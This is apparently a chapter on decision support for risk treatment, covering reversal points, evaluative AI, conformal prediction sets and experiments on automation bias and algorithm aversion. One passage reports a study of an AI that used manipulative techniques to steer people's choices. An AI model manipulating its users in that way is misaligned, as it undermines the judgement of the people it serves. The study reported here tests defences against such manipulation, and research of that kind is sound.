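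Near the boundary, a mistake costs little on average. Mistakes cost more further out, and underestimating the chance can cost more than overestimating it. If the true chance is 0.2%, a plant that raised its electrics wastes about $0.2 million a year compared with doing nothing. If the true chance is 7%, it loses about $0.8 million a year compared with doing both. A manager who can't narrow the range may reasonably pay something extra to guard against the larger loss.

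An advisory system should print the reversal point, where the cheapest option changes, beside the ranking. For example, it could report that raising the electrics is cheapest up to a flood chance of 2.33%, and that the estimated chance is 2%. The program already has the data this needs. The manager can then ask whether the chance of a flood is above or below 2.33%. A surveyor or a hydrologist may well know something about that, whereas it is hard to answer whether the ranking is right.

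### One answer, a list, or the evidence

The system's designer must also decide how much of this to show on the screen. A single recommendation is the quickest to read but leaves out the most. A manager who saw only "raise the electrics" would not learn that the wall came out $50,000 a year worse.

A recommendation also reflects an attitude to risk, which influences the people who receive it. *Assessing the Credibility of Decisional Guidance Delivered by Information Systems* (Hardin, Looney and Moody, 2017) reports two studies in which people made repeated choices under risk and uncertainty. Both aggressive and conservative suggestions influenced their choices. Marking the source as having low credibility partly counteracted this influence, so people took more risk after conservative suggestions and less after aggressive ones. Such a label pushes people away from the advice whether or not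 the advice is good. If a system recommends the option with the lowest expected loss, the screen should state that rule, because a cautious decision-maker might have chosen a different rule.

A ranked list at least shows the runner-up, but it hides how far apart the options are. On expected loss, the wall is $50,000 worse than the electrics and $150,000 better than the combined plan, yet the list shows both gaps as one place. Printing the totals shows the size of each gap, but the top item can still draw most of the attention. An unranked set avoids this but leaves the decision-maker to do the comparing, which is hard unless the screen sets out the options side by side against the same criteria. There is some evidence that such displays help. Pfaff and colleagues (2013) found that people who could explore their options visually made faster and more accurate decisions.

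In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) would go further and drop the recommendation altogether. He describes two imaginary friends, both with good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right answer and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster, but the vote was not a fair test because the names favoured Prudence.

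Miller calls software of the second kind *evaluative AI*. The system may first filter out unlikely options. The person then picks an option to examine, the system lists the evidence for and against it, and the person either moves on to another option or decides. In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three. For one of these, basal cell carcinoma, it lists the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against. An explanation attached to a recommendation would usually include only the evidence for the recommended option and against the alternatives.

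If the plant manager selected the wall, the system would show the points for and against it. The wall keeps water off the site in four floods out of five, protects the staff and the river as well as the equipment, and is the cheapest option if the flood chance is between 2.33% and 5%. However, it costs $0.35 million a year more than raising the electrics and leaves a 0.4% yearly chance of losing the full $50 million.

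Miller insists on counterevidence partly because of a study by Rudolph (2003) of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence that it was wrong.

*Explainable AI is Dead* is a position paper with no experiment, but Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested its proposal in *Towards the New XAI*. They expressed the evidence as *weight of evidence*, the logarithm of how many times likelier an observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, a reading three times as likely from a faulty pump as from a sound one has a weight of about +0.48 in base 10, and a reading half as likely has a weight of −0.30. The sign shows whether a reading supports the hypothesis or counts against it, and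 the weights of independent readings can be added together. People who received evidence in this form decided more accurately and relied less on the machine than people who received a recommendation or an explanation alone. However, they failed to use the machine's help when it was right slightly more often than the recommendation group did.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one research group testing its own idea. Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the method takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a recommendation. Miller therefore reserves the method for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person answers for the result and has time to explore. It would suit choosing a flood defence, but not screening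 300 loan applications a day. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) provides free software that applies the approach to images, again using skin cancer as the demonstration.

Evaluative AI leaves a further gap in risk treatment. Miller lists six things that good decision support should help with, and concedes that evaluative AI doesn't help with one of them, which is working out how much each outcome matters to the people it affects. That is probably the hardest part at the plant, and the list of objectives has to supply this information.

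### Building a prediction set

A different compromise is to vary the length of the list with the system's uncertainty. A *prediction set* is a short list of answers built to contain the true one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The usual method is *conformal prediction*, which works with almost any model that scores the possible answers.

Suppose a program rates the flood risk of industrial sites as low, medium, high or extreme, and gives a probability for each level. The firm also has 19 past cases, none of them used to train the program, in which engineers later established the true level. The procedure is:

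1. For each past case, take the probability that the program gave to the true level and subtract it from 1. This is the error score. If the program gave the true level 0.7, the score is 0.3.
2. Sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply the chosen coverage by the number of cases plus one: 0.9 × 20 = 18. Take the 18th smallest score as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new site, keep every level whose error score would be 0.85 or less, which means every level with a probability of at least 0.15.

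If the program gives the new site 0.55 for low, 0.30 for medium, 0.12 for high and 0.03 for extreme, the prediction set is {low, medium}. For a clear case, with 0.90 for low, the set would contain only low. For an unclear case, with 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, it would contain all four levels, and the manager could see from the length of the list that the program is little help here.

If the new site is the same sort of case as the 19 old ones, its error score, which is still unknown, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked. In 18 of those places, the score is at or below the cut-off, so the set contains the true level. This 90% rate holds even if the program's probabilities are inaccurate, but a bad program produces long, unhelpful sets.

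Guaranteeing higher coverage requires more past cases, at least nine for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99%. With fewer cases, only the set containing every level meets the guarantee.

### What the 90% leaves out

The 90% figure applies to a long run of cases, not to any one of them, so it would be wrong to tell the manager that this site has a 90% chance of being low or medium. The program could reach 90% overall by including the true level in its set for 98% of ordinary sites, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and for only 18% of unusual ones. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe the sets as personalised. Some methods guarantee coverage within chosen groups, such as sites on tidal rivers, but they need more data for each group.

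The long-run rate also averages over chance differences in which past cases are chosen. With only 19 cases, about one firm in 20 would get a cut-off that catches the true level less than 77% of the time. A few hundred cases would shrink this problem considerably.

Changed conditions are a more serious problem for risk work. The counting argument holds only if the new case is interchangeable with the old ones. If a developer has drained the marsh upstream since the engineers judged the 19 sites, the new case is no longer interchangeable with them and the guarantee fails, but nothing on the screen shows this. Some versions of the method adjust the cut-off as errors come in. That can work for daily forecasts, where the outcome is known the next morning, but a firm may wait decades to learn that it underestimated the risk from a river.

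Hullman and colleagues note that a set of possible outcomes does not show which outcomes are likelier, so there is no single correct way to act on it. They report a result by Kiyani and colleagues (2025) for a decision-maker who knows only the set and wants the best guarantee against bad outcomes. The strategy that achieves this is to treat every outcome in the set as possible, ignore all others, and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss.

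For the plant, this can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the four levels mean yearly flood chances of 0.5%, 2%, 4% and 10%. Within {low, medium}, the worst case is 2%, and raising the electrics is cheapest there. But the two dropped levels have a combined probability of 15% and account for nearly half the expected loss from doing nothing. Under the same cautious rule, doing both would have been the choice if all four levels had stayed. A method that drops unlikely answers removes the part of the range that risk managers worry about most, so the screen should show the probability of the dropped levels as well as the set.

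### How people do with a shorter list

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered trial of whether such sets help people. Each of the 450 participants, recruited online, did one of three tasks: recognising an everyday object photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked unaided, 50 always saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set, whose length varied. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they included the correct answer equally often.

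People answered more accurately with the varying conformal sets than with the fixed lists on all three tasks. The differences were of medium size, and the gains over no help were larger. The sets did not consistently make people faster. Some of the benefit came from the sets being short, with averages between 1.7 and 2.5 answers. When the researchers lengthened the sets for the emotion task from an average of 2.49 to 2.77 answers, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People gained most when the set held just one answer, so a good part of the benefit in effect came from a single recommendation that appeared only when the model was confident.

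The model alone was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task, well above the people it was helping, and it was also more accurate than they were on the names task. People were more accurate than the model only on the objects task, where even the unaided group did better than it did.

Cresswell and colleagues let people answer outside the prediction set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether that freedom helps. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, oven and truck. In the strict version, people had to choose from the prediction set, while the lenient version also let them click "Other" and name any category. Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%.

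The strict version, which limits people to the options in the set, did better than the lenient version across the whole range of useful settings, even though it guarantees a wrong answer whenever the correct one is outside the set. Under the lenient version, people found the correct answer outside the set less often than they chose a wrong answer when the correct one was in the set. These counts overstate the harm of letting people leave the set, because some of the wrong answers were themselves in the set. The direct comparison between the two versions doesn't have this problem, and it favours the strict one.

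*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, shows that a conformal set is often not the one that would make people most accurate. In its example, three answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the person never mixes up the second and third but confuses both with the first. This person is right 49% of the time when shown all three answers, and 60% of the time when shown only the second and third, because they are then right whenever either is true. The best list for accuracy therefore leaves out the most likely answer. This result comes from a simulation, but it is a reason to be wary of using average accuracy as the goal, since few people responsible for a serious risk would accept a screen that could never display the most probable level.

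Choosing an action is closer to risk treatment than naming a photograph is. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out one burning tile. An AI agent scored every burning tile from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only among tiles whose scores were within a set margin of the best, with a little randomness added. The choice widens from only the highest-scoring tile at a margin of 0 to any burning tile at a margin of 1.

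In what Straitouri and colleagues call a toy game, players did best with a margin of about 0.1, scoring 29.65% better than players on their own and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The second gain is small but statistically significant, which means that people improved on the results of an AI that played much better than they did. Still, the AI alone would have delivered nearly all of the improvement over unaided players.

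### Widening first, then narrowing

These results seem to contradict the argument for finding more options. Gettys's students left most of the good actions off their lists, but people do better when a machine removes options.

The difference is that the full list in these trials already contained every option. The photographs had 16 possible categories, which always included the right one, and the map showed every burning tile. Participants only had to choose well, and a shorter list makes that easier. Gettys studied the earlier, separate step of generating options. If a machine narrows the list too early, it will help people choose carefully, but only among poor options.

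The two steps can use the same calculation. The slack in Hop, Skip and Jump and the margin in the wildfire game both keep every plan within a certain distance of the cheapest. Brill's team used this allowance to generate several plans from one, while in the game it narrowed many plans to a few. If the cheapest of the plant's four plans scores 1 and the most expensive scores 0, the wall scores 0.8 and doing both scores 0.2. A margin of 0.1 would leave the manager with only the cheapest plan, and a margin of 0.2 would add the wall.

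The wildfire researchers could find the best margin because they had thousands of games to learn from, but a plant builds only one wall, so somebody has to set the margin by judgement. A tight margin based on expected loss would discard the plan to do both, which the regret rule ranks first. It is safer to start by removing options that another option beats on every criterion, such as a pump that is both weaker and more expensive than another, and then to keep any option that ranks first under at least one reasonable rule or somewhere within the plausible range of the flood estimate. This removes none of the plant's four plans, but it would remove many options from a list with 20 versions of a pump.

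The evidence for forbidding the decision-maker to go outside the short list comes from tasks with a complete list of options, a known right answer, many repetitions and mistakes that do little harm. Rating thousands of small sites for flood risk is fairly similar, but choosing a treatment for one plant is not, partly because a treatment can't be "true" in the way that a risk level can, so there are no past cases from which to calibrate a 90% guarantee. People and machine in these trials also looked at much the same picture or map, whereas a plant manager may know that the company plans to leave the site in two years. That would be a strong reason not to build the wall, but no ranking would reflect it unless someone had entered it. For decisions of this kind, the system should keep the discarded options available and show why each was dropped.

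## Why people follow a wrong recommendation

A screen can show the runner-up, the reversal point and the evidence against the top recommendation, and a plant manager may still approve that recommendation without reading the rest. If the recommendation is wrong, this is automation bias. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, when computers were taking over the monitoring of instruments in airliner cockpits. In their experiments, people readily made mistakes even when the right answer was in front of them.

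### A simulated flight with a fallible aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task with or without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in full.

Eighty students took part, half of them with the aid. Each worked alone at a screen with four parts. In the first, the student continuously used a joystick to keep a drifting target lined up with a symbol for the aircraft. The second showed a map, and the student pressed a button each time the aircraft passed a marker. The third showed gauges, and the student had ten seconds to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone. The fourth showed the aid's messages, which announced each event and gave the action to take. The unaided group got no messages and relied on the map and gauges.

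Every student faced 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. The aid gave the right instruction for 88 of them. It gave no message for six, although the map or gauges showed that the student had to act. It gave a wrong instruction for the other six, and the map or gauges contradicted it. The researchers warned the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the map and gauges were always accurate. These students could therefore catch all of the aid's errors by looking at another part of the same screen.

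Students using a decision aid missed 41% of the events when the aid gave no message, while the unaided group missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The unaided group received no instructions, so it has no comparable error rate.

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students outperformed the others. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of the task as a whole. Skitka's report gives the average number of correct responses, from which the third row below follows by subtraction:

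| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct instruction | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events with no message | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it failed, for a net gain of five. If they kept responding to the aid in the same way, the gain would disappear once it failed on about one event in five, compared with one in eight in the experiment. This count also treats all errors as equally bad, although in a real cockpit five extra correct button presses would not make up for shutting down a healthy engine.

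The unaided group's 3% miss rate in the table is low because of how the researchers scored the six events with no message. They counted a miss only if the student did nothing at all, so the rate measures how often students failed to notice an event, not how often they pressed the wrong button. On the 88 ordinary events, where only the correct response counted, the same group was right about 82% of the time.

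### Five explanations

The experiment shows that people relied on the aid too much, but not why. Psychologists have proposed several reasons, and each would produce a different pattern of errors.

One reason people follow a wrong recommendation is that accepting it takes less effort than working out an answer themselves. They are therefore likely to accept more wrong advice when checking or correcting it takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people who reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. Requiring people to correct the errors they flagged made them engage less with the task and accept more wrong suggestions.

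Saving effort explains the flight experiment less well. Checking took only a glance, and aided and unaided students found the task equally difficult and reported trying equally hard. But the joystick task never paused, so even a glance took attention away from it.

People may also credit the machine with better judgement than their own. This would lead them to follow a wrong recommendation even after seeing the evidence against it, and to follow a machine more readily than a person who gives the same advice. The students in Skitka's study estimated, on average, that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were. However, those who believed that the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59).

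Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test in which professional pilots made a similar error. Before a simulated flight, the researchers reminded the pilots of five indicators, besides the computer's message, that could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the computer reported a fire that did not exist, and nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared. A wish to save effort doesn't easily explain these false memories, which suggests that the message changed what the pilots believed they had seen.

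The evidence that people give machines special authority is weaker when machine advice is compared with human advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, on identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets saw each picture for a few seconds, gave an answer, received advice described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

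The adviser's apparent competence mattered more to the cadets than whether it was a human or an AI. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and about equally often for the human and the AI. A comparison group of 702 young members of the public also responded to human and AI advice at similar rates, but paid no attention to the testing.

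A third explanation is that people pay less attention to problems when a machine is watching for them. This predicts mainly omission errors, and more of them when people have other work to do. Earlier researchers mostly studied automation bias separately from *complacency*, in which people monitor a reliable machine too little to notice when it fails. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that the two overlap, and that both depend on how people divide their attention. Each time the machine is right, its user has less reason to look at the raw information, and nothing happens to show that the user is checking less.

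In one simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed, far fewer controllers noticed a conflict than when they did the whole job by hand. People can also look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows, so where they look doesn't prove that they have checked.

The tracking results from the flight experiment count against a simple version of this explanation. Students with the aid tracked the target about as well as those without it, but they should have done better if the aid had freed attention for the joystick. Either they had little attention to spare or they did not use it for the joystick.

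Anchoring, the pull of the first figure seen on later judgements, predicts a more gradual error, with people settling somewhere between their own answer and the machine's, even if the machine's is bad. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, doctors who examine tissue for disease. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then judged the same images again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen.

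The pull of the machine's figure can be expressed as a weight, w:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × machine's estimate

Suppose an expert would estimate that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and the machine's estimate is 40%. If the expert gives the machine's estimate a weight of 0, the answer stays at 20%. With a weight of 0.5, it becomes 30%. That difference can matter to a patient, because one method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In a statistical model of all 560 aided estimates, the machine's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55.

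Giving advice a weight near a half is sensible when the two estimates are independent and equally good. It becomes a bias when people can't reduce the weight enough for bad advice. In this experiment, the machine's figure influenced experts less when it was worse than their own, but it still influenced them.

The remaining explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with the machine. People often put less effort into a group task than they would alone, and they may treat a machine as a member of the group. If so, those who feel that the machine has taken over part of the job should make more errors. In the flight experiment, the students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more wrong instructions. The correlation was 0.66, the strongest that Skitka reported. But the students answered this question after the task, so some may have been excusing errors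 they had already noticed.

Skitka's team then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring the screen, but the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. The second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems, so the result could be due to either shared responsibility or divided attention. Either way, requiring a second signature on each approval may not double the checking.

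Instructions that made the airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of the instructions double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

These explanations can all be true at once. Attention best explains omission errors, since a person can't weigh an event they never noticed. For commission errors, trust in the aid and a feeling that it shares the responsibility have more support, but much of the evidence is correlational.

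### How often it happens

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed the evidence, focusing on health care. It estimated from pooled results that wrong advice from a decision support system raised the relative risk of a wrong decision by 26%, compared with having no system. If 20 in every 100 unaided decisions would be wrong, about 25 would be wrong with bad advice. In the reviewed studies, people gave up a correct answer for the system's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases.

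The rate was similar in the pathology experiment. In 38 of 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the right side of the 25% line moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In another 29 cases, correct advice moved an expert to the right side. The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average, but slightly more of them moved to the wrong side of the line than to the right side.

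The 7% may overstate the AI's influence. No group of experts judged the images twice without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may have occurred simply because people often vary their answers when they make a difficult estimate a second time.

In the aircraft experiment, cadets switched to the AI's advice in an estimated 8.3% of the trials in which it was wrong, and the public did so in an estimated 18.2%. The rates appear lower, at 3.9% and 9.0%, when they are calculated over all trials, including those in which the AI was right.

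The choice of denominator can make very different results look the same. Skitka's students followed a wrong instruction on 3.9 of their 100 events, the same percentage as the cadets. But the aid gave only six wrong instructions, and the students followed 65% of them. A low number of bad decisions may therefore mean only that the system is rarely wrong. To learn how people respond to errors, an organisation needs to look at the cases in which the recommendation was wrong.

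The gap between the cadets and the public also needs careful interpretation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained. They suggest that the cadets' military and AI training explains it, but acknowledge that the experiment can't prove this. Among other differences between the groups, the public took part in 2022, before most people had used a language model, and the cadets in 2025.

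### Experts doing their own work

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little knowledge of the task and nothing at stake. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) asked whether this could explain why nine of the studies they collected found automation bias while four found little or none.

Five of the studies that found bias recruited online workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who are paid by the task and so have a reason to hurry. Some of these workers had to judge whether a criminal would reoffend, which they knew little about. Two more studies used people with relevant expertise but gave them work unlike their own, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Only three studied experts on realistic tasks, and these found much weaker evidence of bias. (The groups add up to ten, although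 only nine studies found bias, so the counts are approximate.) All four studies that found little or no bias had experts working on tasks from their own field.

This is a good reason not to apply a figure like 65% to an engineer who must defend a flood plan to the owner. Someone who knows the site and will answer for the result can check the recommendation and has a reason to do so. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that the lack of such a reason may account for much of the bias in the earlier studies.

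However, counting studies for and against gives a small study as much weight as a large one, and a small study can easily miss an error that occurs in 7% of decisions. The type of task may also partly explain the results, because most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something they can inspect. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were experts working in a realistic simulation of their own job. Expertise probably reduces automation bias, but the evidence doesn't support relying on expertise alone.

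### Rejecting good advice

People also sometimes reject correct advice. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

Psychologists use *algorithm aversion* to mean rejecting a machine's advice when the same advice from a person would be accepted. Kahn and colleagues use it more loosely, for any failure to follow correct advice from the AI. By their count, this happened in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's, far more often than automation bias did. If these figures are right, the cadets' training may have protected them from bad advice without making them more willing to take good advice.

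The figures are probably too high, though. Each person had five of the easier rounds used in this analysis, and four of the experiment's nine types of advice came from an AI, so there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice for the public and 524 for the cadets. The analysis covers 1,592 and 516, so it seems to include nearly every such round, even those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as averse to the algorithm.

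The same problem would make automation bias look rarer than it was, because a person whose first answer was already wrong had no correct answer to give up when the AI gave the same wrong answer.

The experiment gives little evidence of aversion in the stricter sense, because people changed their answers as often for the AI as for a human analyst. It may instead show that people stick to their first answer whoever disagrees with them, and making the software seem more human would not change that. The pathologists were also reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their earlier estimates, whether or not the AI was right.

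Knowing a little about AI may make automation bias worse. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the aircraft experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the 702 young people in the later comparison. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. But only 25 of the 9,000 answered the questions on AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

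The same person can follow wrong advice at one time and ignore correct advice at another. People tend to lose trust sharply after they first see a machine fail, and they regain it slowly. A manager may approve a flood model's advice for years, notice one embarrassing mistake, and then ignore a correct warning the following winter.

### What makes the bias stronger

Several conditions affect how much people rely on advice, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others, and some of it conflicts.

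*Time pressure* can plausibly lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, since it leaves them less time to check. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists a ten-second countdown for half the images. With the countdown, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure). The pathologists abandoned a correct judgement because of the AI's advice 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without. The resulting errors were larger under pressure, at an average of 28 percentage points from the truth compared with 19, but with so few cases that difference is only suggestive.

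Other experiments have found opposite effects of time pressure. Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people relied more on automation when time was short, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less. One possible reason is that advice takes time to read, so a deadline may lead people to skip it when they can see the answer faster themselves. A countdown also poorly imitates most workplaces, where the pressure comes from having to finish a pile of cases by the evening.

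The *effort of checking* is an explanation with more consistent support. Besides the annotation trial, Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people depended more on an AI as the number of variables in the data increased. They also report heavier reliance in moderately severe cases, where the evidence conflicts. In extreme cases, people may not look at the recommendation at all, because the raw data makes the answer seem obvious.

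Advice about risk tends to be hard to check in the cases where people most want it. A pathologist who doubts a tumour estimate can count the cells. A manager who doubts a 2% chance of flooding next year can't observe the outcome in advance, and checking the records and assumptions behind the figure takes much longer and may not settle the matter.

*Inexperience* generally makes people rely on advice more. Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) found that less experienced physicians were more likely to change their diagnosis when a computer disagreed. In the pathology experiment, reliance fell by about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale with each step up in experience, so someone with over 15 years in the field would rely on the AI about 0.18 less than someone with under five. Relying less protects experienced people from bad advice but may also lead them to ignore good advice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded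 that experts are also susceptible to over-reliance, and that practice alone does not remove it.

Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a decision-maker has checked a recommendation, because a confident person may have checked it carefully or may simply be reassured that it matches their own answer.

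The evidence on whether knowledge of AI matters is mixed. Such knowledge made a difference among the 9,000 adults in Horowitz and Kahn's study, but it did not predict who followed wrong advice in the smaller comparison of cadets and young members of the public. Attitudes to AI may matter more. In the annotation trial, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than people who viewed it favourably.

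*Past reliability* is the least intuitive condition, because improving a system can make its users worse at catching its errors. In a review of the research, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Frequent errors remind people to check, but when a system is reliable, checking is usually a waste of time and people learn to see it that way.

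Whether people are right to follow a recommendation without checking it depends on how much an error would cost as well as how often errors occur. Suppose a check uses $50 of an engineer's time and always catches a mistake. If an uncaught mistake costs $500, checking pays only when more than one recommendation in ten is wrong. If it costs $1 million, checking pays when more than one in 20,000 is wrong. Trusting a system that is right 99% of the time can therefore be reasonable when a mistake would cost $500 but reckless when it would cost $1 million. People learn from experience how often a system fails, but they may never experience the failure that would cost the most.

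When an event is rare, a system can seem reliable for years even if its estimates are wrong. Suppose the riverside plant's software puts the yearly chance of a flood at 2%, but the true chance is 10%. If each year is independent, the plant still has about a 21% chance of going 15 years without a flood. The staff would then think they had good reason to trust the estimate, though it is only a fifth of the true chance.

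## Working methods that keep the decision-maker judging

A working method sets out what the decision-maker does before, during and after seeing a recommendation. It gives staff at the riverside plant specific steps to follow, which a warning to be careful after 15 dry years does not. Researchers have tested several such methods, mostly on short tasks with known answers, and the results are mixed.

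### Judging before the advice appears

The simplest method is for the person to answer before seeing the system's answer. Before opening the recommendation, the plant manager would read the river records and the surveyor's report, then write down an estimate of the flood chance, a preferred treatment and what would justify changing it. If the two answers differ, the manager has a specific point to check.

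*Cognitive forcing* is any step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. The best-known trial, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), had 199 participants and tested three versions: answering before seeing the recommendation, waiting for it, and having to ask for it. Together, these reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

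A later study, *AI Watchdog* (2026), found no added benefit from cognitive forcing. It tested ways of protecting people from an AI that used manipulative techniques to steer their choices. Without protection, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. Adding cognitive forcing to the same warnings resulted in a rate of 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two, so the forcing may have done no harm.

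Answering first also does not stop people from abandoning a correct answer. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, then let them change their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. On average, participants made 0.6 changes from wrong to right and 1.0 from right to wrong, so the advice left them slightly worse off. The researchers had altered the data to make the AI wrong half the time, so these rates do not predict what would happen with a good system. But an organisation that records first answers can count the same changes to find out whether its own system's advice is helping.

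Writing an answer down may also make people cling to it. The West Point cadets and the pathologists tended to keep their first answers even when the advice was right. Suppose a person is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and the system in 90%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the person alone is right in 80 and the system alone in 180. If a method makes people ten percentage points less likely to switch whenever they disagree with the system, it prevents 8 errors and causes 18. Unless the errors it prevents are much more harmful than those it causes, the method is worthwhile only if it makes people better at judging when to switch, rather than just less likely to do so.

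Like evaluative AI, answering first suits infrequent decisions with high stakes, because it takes about as long as deciding without the system.

### Telling people where the system fails

A warning takes much less time. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of cells.

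In the first experiment, 175 students received different information about the AI. Those who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the samples on which it failed, compared with 20% for students who read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who received no figure. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the assisted task.

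The second experiment used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Error rates on the samples with wrong advice were about 17% with the warning and 30% without it. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that had no AI. While the advice was on the screen, error rates did not differ significantly between the warned group (32%) and the unwarned group (35%). The group without AI misclassified only 4% of the same samples. Whether the AI's mistakes were false alarms or missed cases made no significant difference in either experiment.

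Vicente and Matute also tested whether people kept making the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. In the third experiment, the error rates at that stage were 15% for the warned group, 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for the group that had never had the AI. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this experiment supports the claim only weakly, and the second experiment supports it better.

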